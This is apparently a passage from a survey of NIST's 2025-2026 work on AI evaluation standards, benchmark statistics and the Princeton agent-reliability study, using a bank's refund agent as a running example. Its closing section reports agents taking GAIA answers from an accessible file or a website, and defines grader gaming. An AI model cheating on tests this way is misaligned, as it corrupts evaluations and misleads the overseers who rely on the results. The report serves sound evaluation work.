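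Even when a requirement is testable, the results are often probabilistic and apply only for a limited time. If a new scam in June produces a type of dispute that wasn't in the bank's March sample, the agent's accuracy may fall even though nobody has changed the agent. NIST says an organisation may need to evaluate the system continuously or at regular intervals, depending on the objectives. It also wants evaluators to report what they couldn't measure, how uncertain their results are, how far the results generalise, and why they gave one objective priority over another. The vendor would need to add several pages of explanation to its claim of 94% to meet this standard, and the bank should ask for that explanation.

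### The comments of September 2025

NIST asked for comments by 12 September 2025. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, and Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and datasets, welcomed the decision not to prescribe methods. They and others still wanted substantial changes.

Several commenters thought NIST had paid too little attention to problems that nobody has listed in advance. Richards (2025), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, asked NIST to move adversarial evaluation, including red teaming, from the appendix into the main text, because conventional testing may miss vulnerabilities. TechNet's letter includes this request and Richards's seven others, so the two probably shouldn't count as independent opinions.

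The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, made a similar but more fundamental point. In its example, a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays takes one kind of input and has a narrow range of outputs, so its developers can specify fairly easily what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and its developers may not know beforehand what it can do or what harm it could cause. The Forum therefore wanted a separate appendix on such models.

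This is a fair criticism of the path in Clause 5. NIST defines evaluation as a judgement against documented criteria, and the bank wouldn't have written a criterion about splitting one refund into three before it had seen an agent do it. But the bank could set an objective of finding ways to get refunds that customers aren't owed, give a red team two weeks to look for them, and turn each discovery into a new requirement. NIST already lists misuse among its typical concerns and wants organisations to keep their objectives and criteria up to date, but the outline lacks an explicit step for turning unexpected findings into requirements. TechNet suggests a helpful distinction between confirming that a system meets its requirements and searching for unknown flaws.

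Hugging Face argued that TEVV is only one approach to evaluation, alongside benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Under NIST's definitions, scoring a system on a benchmark is a form of testing, and a study of impact could be an evaluation. Exploratory testing is harder to fit into those definitions, for the same reason as red teaming.

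TechNet wanted a dedicated section on agents. It suggested testing whether an agent can interact safely with databases, other software and other agents, and whether it keeps to its intended objective when someone tries to divert it. It also asked for guidance on evaluating long-term planning and unintended consequences. NIST's general account of complexity covers some of this, but has nothing specific about actions, such as which ones an agent should have permission to take or whether an organisation can reverse them. NIST intends the main text to apply to every type of AI system, so guidance on agents may fit better in a worked example in the first appendix than in a new section.

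The American College of Radiology, which runs a registry that tracks how AI models perform in radiology practices, called NIST's treatment of monitoring after deployment inadequate. Richards and TechNet also asked for continuous monitoring, and TechNet wanted further testing whenever key metrics change. NIST says only that plans "may need to include" continuous evaluation. That seems too weak for an agent that moves money, because a new scam or a new model would affect customers immediately.

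TechNet proposed a library of mathematically defined metrics for organisations to choose from, so that buyers could compare results from different vendors. Hugging Face wanted accepted thresholds for reliability and validity, confidence intervals, and rules on contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. It cited analyses in which roughly 3% of benchmark questions could be retrieved directly from public sources, and performance dropped by 15% once that leakage was removed. NIST mentions contamination only in its plans for the appendices.

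NIST seems right not to set thresholds, because organisations differ in how much error they can tolerate. The case for reporting rules is stronger. A requirement to publish a measure of uncertainty with every score wouldn't commit anyone to a particular metric, and it would help the bank judge whether the difference between two vendors' scores is meaningful.

Richards and TechNet asked for a standard way to classify how serious a finding is. TechNet proposed adapting the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. NIST's outline mentions directing effort according to risk but includes no severity scale. With a scale, the bank would have to record errors that delay a refund by a day separately from errors that send it to a stranger, instead of combining them in the vendor's 6%. It would still have to judge how many of each it could accept.

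The Frontier Model Forum would also compare a system's risk with the risk from the alternatives, including tools without AI. It had dangers such as biological weapons in mind, but the bank could apply the same reasoning to its clerks. If the clerks pay the wrong person in one case in 4,000, an agent that does so in one case in 2,000 would meet the bank's requirement but make the mistake twice as often.

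The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 US organisations, wanted tests for bias based on race, gender, disability and age, civil rights impact assessments, independent audits and continual engagement with affected communities. It warned that without accountability, TEVV would become a "checkbox exercise".

NIST already asks for independent assessors and input from interested parties. Its list of typical concerns doesn't include discrimination, although the AI Risk Management Framework has a subcategory on fairness and bias. The White House's instructions on diversity, equity and inclusion, issued the same month, may be one reason. The list contains only examples, so the bank could add discrimination, but an organisation that considered only the listed concerns would miss it.

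NIST can't use a voluntary standard that it plans to hand over to force companies to run these tests. Adding discrimination to the list would be easy, though, and some forms of it are quite testable. The bank could submit the same dispute many times under different customer names and compare the outcomes.

Most of the smaller requests concerned matters that NIST had touched on but not developed.

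| Request | Made by | What the outline already contains |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on checking the origin of models from suppliers | Richards, TechNet | A bullet point on managing third parties and supply chains |
| Separate treatment of models and systems | Frontier Model Forum | Both words, without definitions |
| Clarity on whether the standard covers formal assessments of conformity | Frontier Model Forum | A mention of conformity as one reason for TEVV |
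| Examples from particular sectors | Richards, TechNet | A plan for worked examples, with no sectors named |
| Consistency with ISO's existing AI vocabulary | American College of Radiology | A promise to follow ISO/IEC definitions as closely as possible |

### Status in December 2026

NIST's next step was to turn the outline and the comments into a draft. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide presentation by Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, described that work as under way. But NIST's project page of 30 July 2026 still listed only an outline for TEVV, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a draft by early December, more than 16 months after the outline. That is slow for a project that NIST set up partly to speed up standards. A draft would still have to go through further rounds of comments, INCITS/AI and SC 42, so an international standard based on this work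 is probably years away.

The companion project on documentation started later but has moved faster. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), in September 2025 and the first full draft in July 2026. That draft was the first document NIST had released in the pilot, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), and the comment period ended on 16 September. The project may have moved faster because it is easier to agree on what information a developer should publish than on how an organisation should test a system. The two projects overlap, since NIST asked reviewers of the documentation outline how its templates should describe TEVV.

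On 29 May 2026 NIST announced that its AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up in 2023 with more than 280 organisations, would become the NIST AI Consortium and concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups works on the TEVV zero draft, and another is preparing templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and TEVV itself. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

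The arrangement is slightly at odds with the aim of broadening participation, because only organisations can join, each has to sign a research agreement, and members may describe their involvement in public only in wording that NIST has fixed. However, anyone can email NIST suggestions for the TEVV draft. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans another task group, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. The group is meant to discuss how to respond to incidents, but its work could help to fill the gap that TechNet identified.

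NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the TEVV-Athlon draft on 7 August. That draft is separate from the zero draft and doesn't replace it. A later draft of the standard may have "SI" instead of "AI" in its title, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) does. The latter is a November call for comments on a different evaluation draft.

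## Benchmark practice and the statistics of scores, January–February 2026

On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and works with the companies that build them, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers agents as well as models. It gives detailed advice on automated benchmarking, whereas NIST's outline for a general standard, published six months earlier, avoided recommending particular methods. On 19 February NIST published AI 800-3, a report on how to calculate and interpret benchmark scores.

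In an automated benchmark, software grades the system's results, either by applying a rule or by asking another language model to judge them. The bank could run such a test overnight and repeat it whenever the vendor changed the agent. The vendor's figure of 94% probably came from this kind of test.

CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI. In the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI says it also hopes to help people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists. The bank employs both technical staff and people who only read the results.

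### Where automated benchmarks work

CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but thinks they may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a trade-press summary by Smith (2026), reports that benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less effective when the evaluation is subjective, when conditions keep changing, or when a person is part of the process.

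Many card disputes meet all three conditions. For example, when a hotel charges a customer twice for the same night, the agent receives a message and an account record in a known format, software can check afterwards whether the right sum reached the right card, and the correct answer will be the same next year.

Other parts of the agent's job don't suit a benchmark. People will disagree about whether an email to a bereaved customer is tactful. The right response to a new scam may change from week to week. When the agent passes a case to a member of staff, the outcome depends partly on what that person does next, which a benchmark doesn't include. To assess these parts, the bank would need reviewers or a field test like the one in the ARIA pilot.

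*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July guide that builds on CAISI's draft, warns that a decision to automate can push evaluators towards qualities that software can easily score, and they may not notice the shift. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The Network recommends treating the decision to automate grading as a separate design step and checking the automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

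### Objectives and the choice of benchmark

The draft contains nine practices in three parts.

| Part | Practices |
|---|---|
| Define objectives and select benchmarks | 1.1 Define the evaluation objectives; 1.2 Select benchmarks that meet them |
| Implement and run | 2.1 Design the protocol; 2.2 Write the code; 2.3 Run the evaluation and track results; 2.4 Debug it |
| Analyse and report | 3.1 Analyse the results statistically and quantify uncertainty; 3.2 Share details and data; 3.3 Report qualified claims |

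Under Practice 1.1, an evaluator documents how someone will use the results and what capability or other quality the test is meant to measure. CAISI calls the latter a construct, meaning a measurement concept. The bank might write that it will use the results to decide whether the agent can issue refunds without approval, and that the construct is the agent's ability to reach the outcome the bank's rules require.

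The intended use affects the choice of statistic. If the bank only wants to rank three vendors, average performance may be enough. If it wants to know how badly things could go, it needs the worst results, which the average would hide. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes passages in which CAISI lists the measurement of worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The Network gives the example of a hiring program. One firm may want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones, so they should score the same program differently.

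Practice 1.2 is to work out what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it measures the concept directly or is a proxy. For the bank, a public set of customer-service tasks would be a proxy, because the customers and refund rules in it belong to other businesses. On a page about open questions in measurement, NIST observes that claims about an AI system's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, often don't match what the benchmark measured.

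The International Network also advises evaluators to read the test items where they can, and to avoid benchmarks so easy or so hard that every system gets much the same score. They should consider whether the items are numerous and varied enough, and whether the questions may have leaked into training data. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk of leaks and makes it harder for developers to train towards the test. Training towards the test is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it.

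The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, applied the draft to a test of whether several language models would steer homebuyers towards or away from particular neighbourhoods by race when recommending houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, concludes that the first part of the draft contains the highest-stakes decisions. A team that defines its objective as helpful recommendations can follow the other seven practices perfectly and never look for steering.

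The letter doesn't include the housing results, so readers have only NFHA's description of what went wrong, but the reasoning is sound and applies to the bank. NFHA wants evaluators in fields such as housing and lending to test for disparate treatment, where a system responds differently to identical inputs from people in different groups, and disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group overall. Software can test for disparate treatment by swapping customers' names. Disparate impact is harder to test for because the harm could come from a rule that looks neutral, such as refusing disputes without a scanned receipt, so the bank would need a realistic sample of its customers.

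### Running the test on an agent

An evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for running a test. The draft gives four design principles for protocols: comparability, external validity (how well the test conditions match real use), cost control and performance optimisation. The Princeton researchers would add agent reliability as a fifth.

The principles can conflict. To make the test comparable, the bank would give both vendors' agents the same instructions. But each vendor has written instructions that suit its own agent, and customers will use the agents with those instructions. The Network would keep the grading identical in every case and decide how far to standardise the rest according to the purpose of the test. For a purchasing decision, the bank should probably let each vendor set up its own agent.

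Performance optimisation means adjusting the prompts and settings until the test shows what the system can do. If a vendor tries 30 versions of the instructions on the same tasks and reports the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. The Network recommends keeping separate tasks for the final score. Its rule of thumb is to use a handful of items for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result, though it says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

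That caveat matters for agents, whose benchmarks are often small because each task needs its own simulated environment. With 50 tasks, the rule would leave 10 to 15 for the final score, too few for a precise estimate. The bank would do better to tune on 10 tasks and keep 40 for the final score.

Evaluators of agents also have to settle several matters that don't arise with a list of questions. The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes safety credentials for agents, praises the draft's coverage of these matters in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

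- **Scaffolding** is one of the protocol settings, so evaluators should choose and record it like any other.
- **Budgets** limit the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), time or money an agent can spend on a task.
- **Stopping conditions** determine when an open-ended task is over. Without them, an agent that is stuck could go on looking up the same account indefinitely.

A budget can change the result a great deal. Suppose the bank's agent settles 60% of difficult disputes when it can spend 20 cents on each and 75% when it can spend a dollar. If the vendor measures at a dollar and the bank runs the agent at 20 cents, the bank will get the lower rate. The evaluator also has to decide how to count a run that reaches its limit. A research agent that runs out of time has failed, but an agent that gives up on a dispute after two minutes and passes it to a person may have produced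 a good outcome for the bank.

The choice of tools needs similar care. Smith notes that CAISI considers internet access a particularly important decision, because an agent that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. Removing access prevents this but makes the test less realistic if the agent will have access at work. The bank could avoid this trade-off by writing its own disputes and never publishing them, which would keep the answers off the web.

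The remaining practices in the second part are mostly good software engineering. The Network suggests starting with small runs to catch mistakes before spending much money, and keeping complete logs that include the model version, provider and settings. The provider matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities when offered by different companies, for instance if one limits how much text it can take in at once.

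Debugging includes reading what the system did. NFHA used automated scoring in its housing test, but people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. NFHA also found that an evaluation can stop working when a provider retires the model used as judge. If this happened to the bank, its March and September scores would come from different judges, so they wouldn't be comparable. With complete logs, the bank could have the new judge regrade the March results.

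### Analysing and reporting the results

CAISI wants evaluators to attach a measure of uncertainty to every score. One measure is the standard error, roughly how far a score would typically be from its true value if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with fresh data. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

According to the passages Princeton University's researchers quote, the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can handle the same task differently on another run. The score also depends on which tasks are chosen, and another set of 50 would have produced a different score. CAISI warns that the prompt format or the test environment may shift a result without showing up in the statistical analysis, so a published margin of error is often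 too small.

Under Practice 3.2, evaluators publish details of the protocol and consider giving results for individual tasks as well as the total. Releasing transcripts of what the system did is an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to make qualified claims that don't extend beyond what the benchmark covered. A qualified version of the vendor's 94% might be: "In one run on each of 500 settled disputes from a single US bank, the agent reached the same outcome as staff in 94% of cases (95% confidence interval 92% to 96%)." From that claim, the bank would know which questions to ask next.

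The Box Commons regrets that the draft has no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. NFHA also wants recommendations on what to do when an evaluation reveals harm. CAISI could reasonably leave that to the Manage function of the AI Risk Management Framework, though a reference to it would help.

### Has NIST finalised AI 800-2?

NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the practices above are those of the January draft. Comments closed on 31 March, and CAISI didn't plan to publish them. The letters from Princeton, NFHA and The Box Commons are available because their writers posted them.

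The draft has nevertheless had some influence. In February, NIST (2026) reported that members of the International Network had reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation after a meeting in San Diego, and that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft. The Network's July guide cites AI 800-2 as an initial public draft and relies on it throughout. The guide does not cover evaluations of agents, but refers readers to the NIST draft, among other sources, for scaffolding and the isolated environments in which agents run. Evaluators who follow the guide are therefore using advice on agents that NIST may still change.

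CAISI (now CAISSI) also said in January that it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. NIST's November call for comments concerns one of these, uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves what people can do.

### Two meanings of accuracy

AI 800-3 deals with a problem that Practice 3.1 raises. *New Report*, NIST's web summary of the publication, lists common faults in how people analyse benchmarks. Evaluators may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or misjudge the uncertainty. The summary attributes much of this to the habit of reporting a single accuracy figure, which could answer either of two questions.

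Benchmark accuracy is how well the system performs on the items in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would perform across the wider population of similar items. If the bank tests the agent on 50 disputes, benchmark accuracy concerns only those 50, while generalised accuracy concerns all the disputes that could just as well have been in the set.

The difference can be put in symbols with standard statistics. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent succeeds at task i, and suppose it attempts each of n tasks m times. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the n tasks. Generalised accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the whole population. The same number, the overall share of successful attempts, is the natural estimate of both. Only the standard errors differ:

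- benchmark accuracy: √(W / nm)
- generalised accuracy: √(B / n + W / nm)

W is the variance within tasks, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and measures how much the agent's results vary when it repeats a task. B is the variance between tasks and measures how much pᵢ differs from one task to the next. The second formula adds B / n because the n tasks are a sample, and a different sample could give a different score. More runs per task reduce the W term in both formulas, but only more tasks can reduce B / n.

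### An agent that always passes half its tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks ten times each. It succeeds every time on 25 of them and fails every time on the other 25, so its score is 50%.

Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no variation between runs. W is zero because every pᵢ is either 1 or 0. If the bank ran the same 50 tasks again next week, it would expect exactly the same score. (Ten successes in ten attempts don't prove that an agent always succeeds. An agent with a 74% chance on a task would manage it about one time in twenty. But assume here that it does.)

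Generalised accuracy is much less certain. Every attempt at a given task has the same outcome, so the 500 attempts provide only 50 independent pieces of evidence, one for each task. B is 0.25, so the standard error is √(0.25 / 50), which is 0.071, or about 7 points, and the confidence interval runs from 36% to 64%. Treating all 500 attempts as independent would understate the standard error as √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), which is 0.022, or about 2 points, and give an interval of roughly 46% to 54%.

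The shortcut is therefore wrong for both kinds of accuracy. It gives 2 points, which is too high for the fixed benchmark, where the correct value is zero, and far too low for the population. A comparison of three agents that all score 50% shows that the shortcut would be correct only for an agent equally likely to succeed on every task.

| Chance of success on each task | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy | Treating 500 attempts as independent |
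|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on 25 tasks, 0% on 25 | 0 points | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% on 25 tasks, 10% on 25 | 1.3 points | 5.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% on all 50 tasks | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

With only one run per task, the standard error of generalised accuracy would be 7.1 points for all three agents. Ten runs reduce it to 2.2 points for the last agent and make no difference for the first. A bank that wanted a standard error of 2 points for the first agent would need 625 different tasks. This affects testers' budgets, because repeating a task usually costs much less than building a new one, which needs an invented customer and a checked answer. Repeated runs are still useful, since without them the bank couldn't tell these three agents apart.

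The distinction also affects comparisons. Suppose another vendor's agent always succeeds on the same 25 tasks and on three more, for a score of 56%. It is certainly better on this benchmark, but the evidence that it is better in general comes from only three tasks out of 50. The standard error of the 6-point difference is about 3.4 points (√(0.06 × 0.94 / 50)), and the 95% interval extends from just below zero to about 13 points. NIST found that some pairs of real models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A bank choosing between the two vendors needs generalised accuracy, because its customers' requests will differ from the 50 benchmark tasks.

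### What a mixed model adds

NIST's writers recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of regression that is well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. A simple version for benchmark results is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a − dᵢ

where a is the agent's ability and dᵢ is the difficulty of task i. The left side is the log odds of success, which is 0 when the agent has a 50% chance and about 2.2 when it has a 90% chance. An agent with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, and 27% of the time on a task of difficulty 2.

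The evaluator assumes that the difficulties of tasks in the population follow a bell curve, and estimates the agent's ability and the width of the curve from the results. Averaging the chance of success over the curve gives generalised accuracy. The model is "mixed" because it combines a fixed quantity, ability, with one that varies at random, difficulty. When several systems take the same test, each can have its own ability while they share the task difficulties, so every system's results help to estimate how hard each task is.

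NIST tried this on 22 advanced language models and three benchmarks. It compared three ways of estimating generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Divides the standard deviation of the results by √n | Widest |
| Average over repeated runs | Also runs each question several times | Narrower |
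| GLMM | Also assumes a model of ability and difficulty | Narrowest |

The accuracy estimates were similar under all three methods, so the advantage of a GLMM is precision, but it relies on assumptions that may be wrong. NIST says that the method works when the statistical model is well specified, and that it provides some means of checking the assumptions. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average overstated the uncertainty in the models' scores because it allows for variation in the choice of questions, which a fixed benchmark doesn't have.

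A GLMM also produces information that an average can't. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the labels were poor. This matters if the bank considers giving the agent the disputes its staff think are easy and keeping the rest, because staff opinion may be an unreliable guide to where the agent will go wrong until the bank has tested it.

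The two variances can also differ between tasks with similar average scores. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when repeating the same table problem than when repeating the same logic question, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. An evaluator who wanted to improve the table score could look for what the failed questions have in common. For the logic score, running each question several times and taking the most frequent answer might help.

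All three benchmarks consist of questions for language models, so NIST's results are not evidence about agents that carry out long tasks. Agent tests tend to have fewer items, which leaves less data for checking the assumptions. The statistical model would also be hard to fit to the agent that always passes the same half of its tasks. A 100% chance of success has infinite log odds, so the estimated spread of difficulty would grow without limit. The evaluator would still have 50 tasks' worth of evidence and a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

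### When an organisation's own tasks are different

The 7-point standard error depends on the 50 tasks being a random sample of the population that matters, which benchmark tasks seldom are. People tend to write tasks that are easy to check, often in batches. If the 50 tasks were ten stories with five small variations each, and the agent always got all five variations right or all five wrong, there would be only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error would be about 16 points.

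Even a perfect random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Suppose the 25 tasks that the agent always passes each involve one disputed charge, and the 25 that it always fails involve several. The 50% score then depends on the benchmark's even mix of the two. The agent should settle about 90% of all disputes at a bank where 90% involve one charge, and about 40% at a bank where 40% do.

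A bank can make this correction by multiplying the agent's accuracy on each type of task by that type's share of the bank's cases and adding up the results. The bank needs to know its mix of cases, and the evaluator must have published results for individual tasks, as CAISI suggests. The corrected figure is still uncertain. An agent that passes 25 out of 25 tasks of one type could have a true failure rate of up to about 11% on that type, so the first bank's true figure might be 80% rather than 90%.

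A benchmark score can't be corrected for types of task that the benchmark lacks. Suppose 30% of a bank's disputes concern subscriptions that customers thought they had cancelled, the benchmark contains none of these, and the agent settles 90% of everything else. Its overall success rate at the bank could be anywhere between 63% and 93%. Running the benchmark another thousand times wouldn't narrow that range. If the bank tested the agent on 100 randomly chosen subscription disputes from its own files, the standard error for that type would be 5 points at most, which adds no more than 1.5 points to the uncertainty of the overall figure.

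## Evidence from testing agents in 2026: repeated runs, cheating and harm

A success rate weights all failures equally, even when it comes with a proper confidence interval. The bank also needs to know whether its agent fails on the same disputes each time, whether it breaks rules, and how much damage it does when it goes wrong. Several groups tested agents for these things in 2026. Some also found that agents had cheated on the tests or acted on real people and systems during them.

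### The Princeton study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In March, the same Princeton group commented on AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on benchmarks, relying on an earlier version of the study with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs.

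The researchers took their approach from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control, where engineers treat reliability as several properties and measure them separately from average performance. They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, which is close to the bank's case, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings under the airline's rules. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason in several steps.

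Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated faults in about one in five tool calls, and with altered data formats, such as a date written differently. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules.

From all this the group calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

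| Group | Metrics | What they would tell the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources | Whether repeated attempts at one dispute end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | How much of its usual success rate the agent keeps when a tool times out, a data format changes or a customer phrases a request differently |
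| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether a stated confidence of 80% means success 80% of the time, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and a combination of the two |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | How often the agent breaks no rule, and how serious the violations are when it does |

### How the scores work

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always passes the same half of its tasks scores 50% for accuracy and a perfect 1 for consistency. The group intended this. Once the bank knows which disputes such an agent fails on, it can send them to staff.

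The formula corrects an earlier one. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the group's latest scores, the original formula gave zero to any task on which the attempts didn't all have the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint, gives scores of 30% to 75% under that formula. Those scores can still be read as the share of tasks on which an agent got the same result five times out of five. With the new formula, and a somewhat different set of models, the range is 0.55 to 0.87.

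These newer scores are slightly too high, because five attempts will partly agree by chance. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is q and it makes k attempts, its expected score is (2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)/k. An agent with a 50% chance on every attempt should score zero, but with five attempts it would average 0.2.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the usual success rate, with a maximum of 1. If the agent settles 80% of disputes normally and 60% when customers reword their messages, it scores 0.75 for robustness to rewording. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

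The group calculates overall reliability by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. It reports safety separately because including it in the average could obscure rare but catastrophic failures.

### Reliability and average success

Three rows from the tracker show the pattern.

| Agent | Success rate | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
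|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Highest reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Lowest success rate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months of new models, success rates rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The difference is smaller than it looks, because even the weakest agent scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves less room for improvement. Comparing how far each agent is from perfect is fairer. The agent with the highest success rate fails about a quarter as often as the weakest agent, and its reliability falls about half as far short of perfect. Reliability still lags, but it is related to success rate to some extent, as the six agents with the highest success rates are also the six most reliable.

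Most of the difference between the strongest and weakest agents is in predictability. The group describes its metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score partly depends on it. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. Since the agents on τ-bench were severely overconfident, part of the apparent gain in predictability is probably the gain in accuracy counted again. If so, the group's main conclusion is stronger than its totals suggest.

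Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The group thinks τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, which would be mildly encouraging for a bank with written rules and a fixed set of tools.

Some of the detailed findings are more useful to the bank than the overall score. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their usual success rate when tools failed, but only two did so when the instructions were reworded. The bank's customers will phrase the same complaint in hundreds of ways, so it should test how agents handle rewording. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a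 task.

The discrimination scores look the most worrying for the bank, which wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff. A score of 0.5 means that the agent's confidence is no better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, scored 0.54. Suppose the bank sent staff the fifth of cases in which that agent was least confident. With perfect discrimination, those would be exactly the failures. At 0.5, they would be an almost random selection, and the agent would still get about 20% of the remaining cases wrong.

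### Limits of the study, and what the group asked NIST to change

The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold could give quite different results. The group acknowledges that other choices of metrics would be reasonable. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Where possible, the group also minimised the randomness in the models' word choice, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

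Rabanser and colleagues also discuss whether agents might become so accurate that their unpredictable failures are rare enough to ignore. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision, and doubt that current agents are on track for it. A straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The study doesn't test these judgements.

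In its comment to NIST, the group pointed out that the AI Risk Management Framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, whereas benchmark evaluations measure almost nothing but accuracy. Princeton University's researchers asked for changes to most of the draft's practices:

- Evaluators should list reliability among their objectives, especially for agents.
- They should choose benchmarks that allow repeated runs, reworded inputs, confidence ratings and explicit rules that an agent can break.
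- They should be warned that grading errors distort reliability scores. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.
- They should report how results vary between runs, how severe the failures are, and whether a person will check the agent's work in practice.
- They should never present a single run as proof that a system can do something reliably.

CAISI's draft treats the number of attempts per task as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty, while the Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The group's case is strong for an agent that moves money without supervision, but the bank also needs as many different tasks as it can afford. As a compromise, it could run 500 old disputes once and 50 of them four more times. Those 700 runs would give it a decent estimate of the success rate and a rough idea of how much results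 vary between runs.

### When an agent cheats

While preparing the final version of the study, the group found that its agents could get hold of GAIA's answers. A file in a folder the agents could open contained the correct answer, and in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the whole answer set. The group closed these routes before running the final tests.

In a December 2025 CAISI write-up, NIST defines cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, so that the result is no longer valid. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. CAISI distinguishes between solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task.

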